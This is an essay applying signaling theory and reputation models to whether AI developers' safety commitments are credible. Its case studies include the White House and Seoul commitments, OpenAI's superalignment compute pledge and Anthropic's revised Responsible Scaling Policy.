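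Trial and error may not solve the problem either. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) ran four learning algorithms on small signaling games. The algorithms mostly settled on outcomes in which any player that changed course alone would do strictly worse. Some of these outcomes were separating and others were pooling.

A sincere developer may prefer pooling, in which nobody tries to signal and outsiders keep their original belief. It would then end up with $240 million. If outsiders instead gave full credit for a delay of 8 weeks and none for less, it would delay and end up with $200 million. Signaling can leave Spence's able applicants worse off for the same reason. The public might still want to know which developers are sincere.

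### The cost of cheating

*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) showed that a signal can be honest without being costly to the honest animal, because honesty depends on what it would cost to cheat. Many biologists had long thought that honest signals had to be costly to the animals sending them. That idea came from Amotz Zahavi, who explained the peacock's tail as a handicap that only a fit male could bear.

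Their simplest example is an animal that can advertise any quality up to its true one at no cost but dies if it exaggerates. Every animal then advertises its true quality, and none bears a cost. An observer who measured only the honest animals' costs would find none and might wrongly conclude that the signals were worthless.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved for a broad class of models that honesty can be stable whether the signal's cost to honest senders is positive, zero or negative (meaning that they benefit from the signal itself). This does not guarantee that honesty will develop, since senders and receivers may settle into a partly dishonest pattern instead.

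This matters for a common objection to developers' safety measures, that the company would have wanted to do the same thing anyway. Suppose the sincere developer in the delay example values the added safety at $200 million a week instead of $100 million. Each week of delay leaves it $50 million better off, so it would wait even if nobody were watching. An insincere developer would still lose by copying any delay of more than four weeks, so a five-week delay separates the types as well as before, although the sincere developer has sacrificed nothing. The sincere developer may not even think of the delay as a signal, and Spence made the same point about applicants who go to college.

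The objection succeeds only if even an insincere developer would have wanted the delay anyway. If a week spent fixing faults saved every developer $200 million in refunds and lost customers, they would all delay out of self-interest. Spence noted that education would likewise stop being a signal if it were productive enough for everyone to get it.

### An experiment with signal costs

In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022), Számadó, Samu and Takács tested these ideas on 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a computer secretly assigned half of the senders to be high-quality and the other half low-quality. Each sender chose one of two meaningless symbols. A receiver, who saw only the symbol, then decided whether to give the sender a prize worth 1,200 Hungarian forints. Every sender wanted the prize, but the receiver earned money by giving it to high-quality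 senders and refusing it to low-quality ones.

The researchers had high-quality senders pay 100 forints, pay nothing, or receive 100 forints for using the stronger symbol. They also varied how much more the stronger symbol cost than the weaker one. In one condition, the two symbols cost the same. In another, the stronger symbol cost both types of sender 1,500 forints more. In the third, it cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more but high-quality senders only 200 more, so that only cheating cost more than the prize.

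Senders chose the honest symbol 49% of the time when the symbols cost the same, 56% when the cost difference was the same for high- and low-quality senders, and 71% when it was larger for low-quality senders. The amount high-quality senders paid had no significant effect. Senders chose honestly 60% of the time when high-quality senders paid to use the honest symbol, 57% when it was free for them, and 59% when they received money for using it.

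Even in the best condition, the types did not separate completely. By the last rounds, about 65% of high-quality senders used the stronger symbol, while more than 90% of low-quality senders avoided it. If 65% of sincere developers and 10% of insincere ones delayed a model, an outsider who initially put the probability that a developer was sincere at 0.4 would raise it to 0.81 after seeing a delay and lower it to 0.21 after seeing none. The students had an advantage over people who judge AI developers, because they played each version for 20 rounds and learned the sender's true type after every round.

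### When honest signals can be cheap

Lachmann and colleagues compare peacocks with sparrows to explain when honest senders can avoid bearing a cost. A peacock's genetic quality shows only in the survival and fertility of his offspring, so a female can't check it when she chooses a mate. The cost that deters cheating therefore has to come from growing and carrying the tail. A male sparrow's black bib indicates how well he fights. The bib takes almost nothing to grow, but another sparrow can test him by starting a fight, and sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength.

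A developer's willingness to give up profit may not show until the company faces a hard choice years later, so outsiders have little to judge it by except acts that would be too costly for an insincere developer. A claim about a particular test result is different because somebody else may be able to repeat the test. Such a claim can be credible even if it costs an honest developer little, as long as people do check it and making a false one is costly.

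However, punishment by the audience can also harm honest signalers. A sparrow that misreads an honest bib may start a damaging fight. Similarly, if regulators punish false safety claims severely but often misunderstand technical reports, honest developers will suffer too, and may respond by saying less. Developers can reduce that risk by making precise claims.

### Warnings between rival laboratories

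A rival has particular reason to distrust a laboratory's warning of danger, because the laboratory would benefit if the rival slowed down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) examines two competing AI laboratories in this position. Each gets evidence about an AI risk from a private early-warning system, and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other.

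The model's first result is a *hysteresis trap*. Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed. Because each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, it waits for too high a risk before acting, so the laboratories fail to act together even after compelling warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each laboratory would start the safety project at a 10% risk of catastrophe if the other did, but only at a 40% risk if it had to act alone. If both find evidence of a 25% risk and neither trusts the other to act, neither starts the project, although each would prefer that both did.

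Sharing the evidence might break the deadlock, but the second result is that a laboratory can undermine trust in what it shares by selecting the most alarming parts. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance a model is dangerous. The laboratory has ten independent tests, each of which raises an alarm on half of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the laboratory announces one test in advance and that test raises an alarm, the rival's estimate should rise to 56%. But if the laboratory runs all ten and reveals only that at least one raised an alarm, the estimate should rise to only 28%, because 65% of safe models would set off at least one test. A rival that saw all ten results could base its estimate on the number of alarms.

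According to the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence on its own. A laboratory that wants its rivals to believe a warning should probably share its testing methods and complete results, including the reassuring ones, so that they can look for the same danger in their own systems. But a rival close to verifying a danger may also be close to creating it, so the most credible warning could arrive late.

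The laboratory could also stop its own work when it issues the warning. With the costs in the delay example, stopping would lose $50 million a week for a laboratory that believed the warning and $150 million a week for one that had invented it. If tricking the rival were worth $600 million, a pause of more than 4 weeks would deter a laboratory from inventing the warning. The rival would still have to consider whether the laboratory was honestly mistaken.

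More openness between rivals does not always help them stop racing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarizes another model, in which AI companies race toward a disaster unless they stop in time. If trust between them is low, they always race to disaster. If trust is intermediate, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. In that case, getting better at detecting whether a rival has stopped can at first make matters worse, because each company does better by waiting for proof that the other has stopped than by stopping first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. Two moderately trusting rivals that agree to limited inspections could therefore lose their chance of stopping early unless the inspections work quickly.

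## Identifying who pays the cost and when

A developer that delays a model loses money every week it waits, whatever it does afterwards, but one that publicly promises to delay loses nothing unless it breaks the promise. James Fearon drew this distinction in 1997 for threats between states. A government *sinks costs* when it spends money on something that doesn't change how attractive fighting is compared with giving way. It *ties its hands* when it makes backing down more damaging to itself, usually by committing itself in public, and it loses nothing if nobody challenges it.

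Quek (2020) pointed out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that these two kinds of cost differ in timing and in whether they depend on the sender keeping its word. Sunk costs come at the start, and the sender bears them whether or not it keeps its word. Tied-hands costs come later, and only if it breaks its word. Two other combinations are possible. *Installment costs* come later, whether or not the sender keeps its word. *Reducible costs* come at the start, but the sender gets some or all of the money back by keeping its word.

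| Mechanism | Act by an AI developer | Who pays, and when | Can the developer recover the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Holds back a finished model for three months of tests | Shareholders, through lost sales, before the launch | No |
| Tied hands | Announces a date by which an outside auditor will start work | The company and the executives who made the promise, later, if they miss the date | It pays nothing if it keeps the promise, but a lost reputation is hard to rebuild |
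| Installment cost | Agrees to fund an independent testing laboratory for five years | Shareholders, every year, perhaps under new management | No, but it may be able to cancel later payments |
| Reducible cost | Pays a deposit to a trustee, who returns it if the company keeps a promise | Shareholders, at the start | Yes, by keeping the promise |

Suppose each of these costs is $200 million. A developer with a sunk or installment cost pays the $200 million whether or not it keeps its promise, so the cost gives it no reason to keep the promise. A developer with tied hands or a deposit is $200 million better off if it keeps its promise than if it breaks it.

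Installments have a further weakness if the developer can cancel them. Suppose it promises $40 million a year for five years and discounts future money at 10% a year. A sincere developer gives up $152 million in today's money, while an insincere one that plans to cancel after two payments gives up only $69 million. The signal is then cheaper for the insincere developer, but separation requires it to be more expensive. Quek notes that such promises may need tied hands to support them. In this example, a $100 million cancellation fee due at the end of the second year would close the gap.

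It also matters who within a company pays. A chief executive who announces a five-year program gets the credit immediately, but a successor may have to find most of the money. Customers who wait for a delayed model also lose out, but their loss is not evidence of the developer's motives.

Many acts combine several mechanisms. In Quek's example of a nuclear base on an ally's territory, building the base is a sunk cost and running it is an installment cost. Reducible costs are also more common than the deposit example suggests, because a sender can invest early in something it will need if it keeps its word. For example, a student can show she is serious about a PhD by taking graduate courses as an undergraduate. CSET lists investment in more interpretable AI models, whose workings people can understand, as a reducible cost. This investment makes inspections cheaper for a developer that has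 promised to inspect its models. But interpretable models also help engineers fix ordinary faults, so an insincere developer might invest in them anyway.

### Quek's experiments

In December 2017, Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one mechanism and to a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from costless to extremely costly. In the reducible version, X had already paid the cost and would get all of it back if it carried out its threat. All participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

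| Mechanism | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high cost made the threat significantly more credible than a free one under every mechanism except installments, where the difference could be due to chance. A low cost helped only when X could recover it. Under the other three mechanisms, people found the low-cost threat no more convincing than the free one. Fearon had suggested a possible reason, which is that a sender that chooses a small signal when it could have sent a large one may reveal that it lacks the resolve for the large one. A developer that sets up a token safety program could have the same problem.

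The table is a poor guide to which mechanism works best. At a cost of 0, the four threats were the same in substance, but their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Differences in wording probably explain that gap, which is wider than the effect of a high cost under three of the four mechanisms. Participants were also told exactly what X paid, which outsiders rarely know about an AI company, and they judged threats rather than promises of restraint.

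### The delayed release of Claude

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, CSET, October 2023) applies Quek's scheme to AI. One of its case studies compares how OpenAI and Anthropic released their large language models.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a *system card*, a report on the model's risks and tests. The three researchers thought the card did little to show OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a modest "research preview", but its success made competitors hurry. Anthropic already had its own chatbot, Claude, and had held it back. According to The Decoder, the researchers wrote that by waiting until another company released a similar product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. They classed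 the revenue Anthropic gave up by waiting as an installment cost.

That classification is only partly right. On any given day, the revenue Anthropic had already missed was a sunk cost, but it could avoid further losses by launching Claude, so nothing committed it to the remaining installments.

The size of the sacrifice is also uncertain. Dario Amodei later said that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. But an act is evidence of a company's motives only through what the company expected to lose at the time, and in 2022 nobody knew what a chatbot would earn. Even OpenAI seems to have expected little attention for ChatGPT. Suppose Anthropic thought launching first had a 5% chance of being worth $10 billion and would otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected loss from waiting was then $500 million, not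 the $10 billion someone might assume in hindsight.

Most outsiders could not see the delay while it was happening, because they could not tell a chatbot the company had kept private from one it had not built. They later had to rely largely on Anthropic's account of its reasons. Amodei said, according to NDTV, that an early release could have pushed other companies to launch models without proper safety checks. In April 2026, by contrast, Anthropic announced that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release and published a 244-page system card for it, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*.

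An insincere company might also have held Claude back in 2022, because it lacked the computing power to serve the public or feared embarrassment if the chatbot said something offensive. Avoiding a race doesn't fully explain the timing either. Once ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, Anthropic could no longer start the race, yet it waited until March 2023 and then opened Claude by invitation only. Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* (2023) noted that this release came in the same week as GPT-4's. OpenAI had also waited. According to its system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent months on safety research before releasing it.

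The delay is still some evidence in Anthropic's favor. If 80% of sincere companies and 40% of insincere ones would have waited in its position, an outsider who saw a 40% chance that Anthropic was sincere should raise that estimate to 57%.

The comparison caused a dispute at OpenAI because Helen Toner was on its board. According to a New York Times report summarized by Futurism, chief executive Sam Altman reprimanded her by email, saying the paper put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection regulator, was investigating it over a data breach. The Decoder reported an allegation that he then manipulated the board to try to replace her.

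The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Toner later said that matters had come to a head after the paper, but she gave a broader reason for the dismissal. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2024), she said that after years of such episodes, the four directors who fired him "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Altman's email suggests he thought a regulator might take the criticism seriously, which would have been reasonable because directors do not usually gain by making their own company look careless.

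### Why reassurance costs more than a threat

Fearon's scheme and Quek's experiments both concern threats, whereas a developer that makes a safety commitment is trying to reassure people. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that reassurance is usually harder.

A state that would fight loses nothing by publicly threatening to, because it never has to back down. It can also buy weapons, which it can use in a war. A peaceful state cannot prove that it is peaceful with so little sacrifice. It can reduce its army, pass up territory or accept an arms treaty that favors the other side, but each of these leaves it more exposed to attack, including by third countries.

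AI developers are in a similar position. A company that wants rivals to believe it will match any new model can build data centers, which it will use if it carries out the threat. A company that wants to show restraint has to give up something, such as a launch or a large training run, which leaves it weaker against competitors that made no such promise. Lachmann and colleagues showed that a signal can be honest without costing an honest sender anything, but such signals are hard to find when the aim is to reassure.

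Many sincere developers may therefore decide that a strong signal costs too much. Suppose 30% of sincere developers would pause alone for six months, and no insincere developer would. An outsider who sees a pause can be sure the developer is sincere. But if the developer doesn't pause, the outsider's estimate of the probability that it is sincere should fall only from 0.4 to 0.32, because most sincere developers wouldn't have paused either.

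Yoder identifies two more obstacles. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while others are strong enough to stop it, and it may behave differently once they no longer are. American observers faced this difficulty with China in the early 2000s, when even a hostile China would have wanted to avoid opposition. A developer that still depends on investors and on the goodwill of regulators may be more cooperative than it would be with a large lead.

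The other obstacle is that a state can blame an unfriendly act on an issue its audience cares little about. Similarly, a developer that lobbies against a safety law can claim to object only to the paperwork, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether that is true. In a negotiation over known disagreements, by contrast, each side usually does better by admitting what it cares about most, since that is where it wants concessions.

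### The four mechanisms in one game

Patell and Guest compare the four mechanisms in a game between two states. State A is about to gain an AI-based military advantage large enough to threaten State B's survival. A may be restrained or aggressive, and B doesn't know which. A sends a signal, and B then decides whether to attack before A gains the advantage. If B doesn't attack, A gains the advantage and decides whether to use it.

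Suppose, with invented numbers, that each state would lose 10 in an early war. If A uses its advantage, B loses 40, and A gains 50 if it is aggressive but nothing if it is restrained. If A holds back, both get 0.

Sunk costs can't reveal which type A is. A restrained state would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would pay up to 60, because peace also gives it the chance to gain 50, so it can copy any payment a restrained state would make. The same is true of installment costs, because A owes them whether or not it uses its advantage.

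Tied hands instead change how an aggressive state behaves. If A would lose 60 by breaking its promise, an aggressive A would end up with −10 by using its advantage and 0 by holding back, so it holds back. Any penalty of at least 50 has this effect, as does a reducible cost of the same size. The two types pool by making the same promise, so B still doesn't know which type it faces. B can safely refrain from attacking anyway, because it needs A to behave well, whatever A's motives.

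The two types separate only under demanding conditions. An aggressive A must prefer an immediate war to a peace in which it doesn't use its advantage, perhaps because it fears that B will catch up. The penalty must also be at least 60, so that an aggressive A doesn't make the promise and break it later.

Patell and Guest add the possibility that an aggressive government later replaces a restrained one. If the chance of this is p and the new government would use the advantage, B expects to lose 40p by waiting and 10 by attacking, so it waits only if p is no more than 25%. But a penalty above 50 would deter the new government too, so a change of government matters mainly when the penalty is smaller.

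The main practical difficulty is making the penalty large enough. Patell and Guest doubt that public embarrassment would outweigh the gains from overwhelming power. They consider an *escrow*, in which a third party holds valuable assets and returns them only if the state keeps its promise. But the state could wait until it had its assets back and then break the promise. One answer is to keep the state's AI chips in another country, which would let the state use them remotely but could seize or destroy them if the state broke its promise. Because the state could use the chips without getting them back, the arrangement would never need to end.

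This model describes states, and only part of it carries over to companies. Its conclusion about sunk costs depends on the signal costing both types the same and the aggressive type gaining more from being trusted. In the earlier example of a delayed launch, waiting costs a sincere developer less because it values the added safety, so a delay can still separate the types. But the example also assumed that trust was worth $600 million to both. If an insincere developer valued trust at more than $1.8 billion, perhaps because it planned to exploit light regulation, it would gain by copying even a 12-week delay, the longest a sincere developer would accept, so no delay would separate them.

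Companies also have an advantage over states, because a court can enforce an escrow agreement against them. A developer could deposit $1 billion with a trustee for two years and forfeit the money if it released a model without the promised tests. The deposit would deter the developer from skipping the tests if doing so was worth less than $1 billion, but only until the trustee returned the money.

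## Estimating what breaking the promise would cost

Few AI developers have put money in escrow to back a safety promise, and most stake only their reputation. A promise that requires no upfront sacrifice can still be worth believing if the developer would lose more by breaking it than it would gain. An assessor therefore has to estimate how likely outsiders are to notice a breach, and how much the developer would lose if they did.

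### Reputation as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when a company will keep a promise that no court can enforce. In their model, customers can't judge a product's quality before they buy it. A company that sells poor goods at the price of good ones makes an extra profit once, and then every customer hears about it and stops paying for quality. Managers who care only about money will still supply good quality if the profits they expect from future sales, discounted to today's value, exceed the one-time gain from cheating.

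The future profits work like a bond that the company forfeits if it cheats. But if competition has pushed the price of good quality down to what it costs to produce, the company has no such profits to lose and will cheat. Klein and Leffler call the higher price that keeps it honest a kind of "protection money".

Their customers notice every breach, which outsiders watching an AI developer do not. With that allowed for, a developer keeps its promise if:

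chance of detection × loss if outsiders find out ≥ gain from breaking the promise

Suppose, with invented numbers, that being trusted on safety is worth $500 million a year to a developer. At a 10% discount rate, receiving that amount every year forever is worth $5 billion today. The developer has promised to spend several months testing a new model and would gain $2 billion by skipping the tests. If the chance of detection is 30%, its expected loss is $1.5 billion, so it breaks the promise. At 50%, the expected loss is $2.5 billion, so it keeps the promise. The expected loss equals the gain when the chance of detection is 40%.

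This assumes that the developer permanently loses its whole reputation. If the public forgave it after three years, the loss would be only $1.24 billion, and the developer would skip the tests even if outsiders were certain to notice. Slow discovery matters less, since a breach that came to light after two years would still cost $4.1 billion in today's money, which raises the break-even chance of detection to 48%. Klein and Leffler pointed out that growth strengthens the bond. If the yearly value of the reputation grew by 5% a year, the reputation would be worth $10 billion, and the break-even chance would fall to 20%.

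Klein and Leffler also assume that customers know which company sold them the bad product. If people blame the whole AI industry when one developer breaks its promise, that developer bears only part of the loss.

A developer's motives affect how much it gains by breaking the promise. Suppose a sincere developer values the added safety from the tests at $1 billion, so it would gain only $1 billion by skipping them. It keeps the promise if the chance of detection is at least 20%, while an insincere developer keeps it only if the chance is at least 40%. Above 40%, both keep the promise, so outsiders can rely on it without knowing whether the developer is sincere.

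If the chance of detecting a breach is between 20% and 40%, only the sincere developer keeps its promise, but outsiders learn little from seeing no breach. At 30%, an insincere developer's breach goes undetected 70% of the time. An outsider who initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the developer is sincere should raise that estimate only to 49% after seeing no breach.

### When one decision may settle the race

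A reputation is worth keeping only if it will still matter later. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows when a company will close, it will cheat in its last period because it has no later sales to lose. Customers expect this and refuse to pay for quality in that period. The company then has no later sales to protect in the period before, so it will cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If customers know only that the company will close some day, the prospect of losing future sales can still keep it honest.

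The race to build advanced AI might end in a similar way. A developer that automated AI research before its rivals might pull so far ahead that customers and governments had to deal with it whatever its record. Nobody knows whether this will happen, so the table shows what the $5 billion reputation would be worth if there were a fixed chance each year that the race ended and a reputation for safety stopped paying.

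| Chance each year that the race ends | Value of the reputation today | Chance of detection needed to deter a $2 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5.0 billion | 40% |
| 5% | $3.2 billion | 63% |
| 10% | $2.25 billion | 89% |
| 20% | $1.3 billion | No chance is high enough |

The gain from breaking a promise can also be much larger in such a race. If skipping the tests raised a developer's chance of winning a $100 billion position by ten percentage points, the expected gain would be $10 billion, twice what the reputation would be worth if it lasted forever.

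Fear of embarrassment may be enough to make a developer publish a report on time but have little effect on whether it launches a model that could decide the race. A long record of keeping promises about reports is therefore poor evidence of whether the developer would keep a promise about such a launch.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangerous abilities, to protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it), to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to publish reports on what their models can do. The commitments carried no penalty for breaking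 them, and the government set up no way to monitor compliance.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, audited all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence only in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

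The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%.

A zero on an indicator means the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance. It does not prove a breach, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. On almost half of the indicators, a company that had complied without publishing anything looked the same as one that had done nothing. The audit is therefore a better guide to the chance of detection than to how often companies kept their commitments.

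Outsiders could see more about some subjects than others. Every company published its models' capabilities, which also serves as marketing. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a program for detecting threats from its own staff, so outsiders could not tell whether any of the other 15 had one. Companies have a fair reason to keep security measures secret, but Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had published something on each security indicator, which suggests that the others could have said more.

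Vague wording also made breaches hard to identify. For instance, the companies committed "generally" to protecting children. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, so Meta earned the point by working with child-safety organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers doubt that commitments this broad mean much.

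Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-made sound and images, but many of them don't build models that make either. Even when a company did what it promised, that doesn't show that the commitment changed its behavior. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report within about six months what they did under each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell which actions the companies would have taken anyway.

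### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. The UK government included that clause in its announcement. The full text, reproduced in the AGORA policy database as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), adds that the companies' approaches "may evolve" and that they will publish their reasons if this happens.

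By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight defaulters, including all three Chinese signatories.

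Anybody can check whether a company has published a document, so the chance of detecting a missed deadline was close to 100%. Writing a framework also takes few resources. Companies that missed the deadline must therefore have expected to lose very little by doing so. Some had little at stake, such as Inflection, which had largely stopped competing to build the most advanced models.

The deadline probably prompted some of the other companies to act. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, the year they were due. But in February 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not delivered everything they had promised, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

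It is much harder to check whether a company is keeping its promise not to deploy a dangerous model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere's framework to 34% for Anthropic's, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not due only to the field's inexperience in writing frameworks.

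Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. Outsiders can't catch a developer exceeding a risk limit if it never defined one.

The frameworks also show that the same commitment can burden some companies more than others. G42, an Emirati company, scored 38% on governance, compared with 12% for Google DeepMind. One explanation Stelling and colleagues offer is that companies behind the frontier can be more ambitious on paper because they face less pressure to carry out what they write. A developer that never expects to build a dangerous model gives up little by making strong promises about one.

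### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute means processing power). The promise was far more specific than most because it gave a number, a purpose and a time frame.

The team never got close to the promised 20%. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI routinely refused its requests for more chips. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share was only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

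Even so, the wording left OpenAI a defense. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until a large allocation in the fourth year. In that last case, nobody could have proved a breach before 2027. OpenAI weakened this defense when it disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024 and reassigned its members. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

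Outsiders could not have measured the shortfall, so detection depended on insiders, who had strong reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared for their jobs or shares. OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back departing employees' vested equity if they criticized the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. While such terms are in force, an assessor should assume a lower chance of detection for any promise that only employees can check.

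The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team, voted to fire Altman and lost his influence as Altman returned. Another said it had existed from the start. If the five are right, OpenAI's leaders may have meant the promise when they made it, and the team then lost the one person with enough influence to hold them to it.

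OpenAI's clearest loss was staff. Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in the same week, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled for compute. At least six other safety researchers had left in the preceding months. Some of these departures had other causes, including the boardroom fight. Any loss of funding was too small to see. In October 2024, less than five months after Kahn's report, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion.

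The following invented numbers illustrate how OpenAI could have profited from breaking its promise. Suppose the compute it had secured by July 2023 was worth $2 billion. Delivering 2% of it instead of the promised 20% would save $360 million. If eight researchers left because of the broken promise and each was worth $20 million to the company, the loss would be $160 million, so breaking the promise would be profitable even if detection were certain. If another 30 equally valuable researchers then refused to join, the loss would rise to $760 million, and a detection chance of about 47% would be enough to make breaking the promise unprofitable. The people who decide not to join may therefore account for more of the loss than those who resign, but outsiders can't count them.

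### Late reports and looser frameworks

Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public in March 2025 and published a report on its safety tests about three weeks later. It had promised at the White House and in Seoul to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations. Google said the report could wait because the early release was experimental. Journalists noticed within days that the report was missing. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. No one has traced any loss of customers or staff to the delay.

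xAI met the Seoul deadline in February 2025 with a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months. It took six. The new version was also weaker in places. Stelling and colleagues found that the February draft committed xAI to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them, whereas the August text says only that the company "may" give such experts access to fuller versions of its publications. Without a record of changes and reasons, they note, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or merely backed away. A company may also test more than its public documents require.

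xAI probably had less to lose than Google, because few customers chose its models for their safety record. The embarrassment that might move a company with a careful image is a weak restraint on one that never had such an image.

OpenAI instead made its promise conditional in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's. Reporters covered the clause the day OpenAI published it, but it is hard to find any loss to the company that followed.

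The duty to announce an adjustment keeps the chance of detection high. But the clause ties OpenAI's safeguards to those of its least careful rival. If four competitors each independently had a 15% chance of releasing such a system in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 48%. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several developers measure risk relative to competitors, they may all lower their standards together. Each could then cite the others' lower standards and claim to have kept its promise.

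### Anthropic's third Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. It later described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean the company would stop when its safeguards fell behind its models, even if no other developer did.

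Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The strict safeguards from the older versions became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it could also revise.

Anthropic announced this change and gave its reasons, so nobody had to discover it. Stelling and colleagues, who were finishing their study at the time, note that the revision came with an explanation.

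Critics objected strongly, but a financial loss is hard to find, given that observers expected a $2 trillion valuation by September. There may have been one anyway, since a company whose sales are multiplying could lose 5% of its customers over a broken promise and still report record growth. Outsiders also can't see how many people decided not to work there.

The known breaches are also a biased sample. They exclude any that remain secret, so an assessor who counted only known ones would overestimate the chance of detection. Of these five, only the compute pledge involved something a company could hide for months, and it took resignations and anonymous sources to reveal the breach.

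Developers seem to fear damage to their reputations, as Altman's reprimand of Helen Toner suggests. But little in the record supports a figure as high as the $5 billion in the example, at least for breaches of this size. Staff have imposed the most visible penalties, while customers and investors have imposed hardly any.

### Plans or promises?

Anthropic's defenders reply that it broke no promise, because safety frameworks were always meant to change. The proposal that launched such policies in 2023 allowed a company to keep building more powerful models if its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried all other ways of preventing this. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's policy had also said that the company might revise it, and the Seoul text allows for changes.

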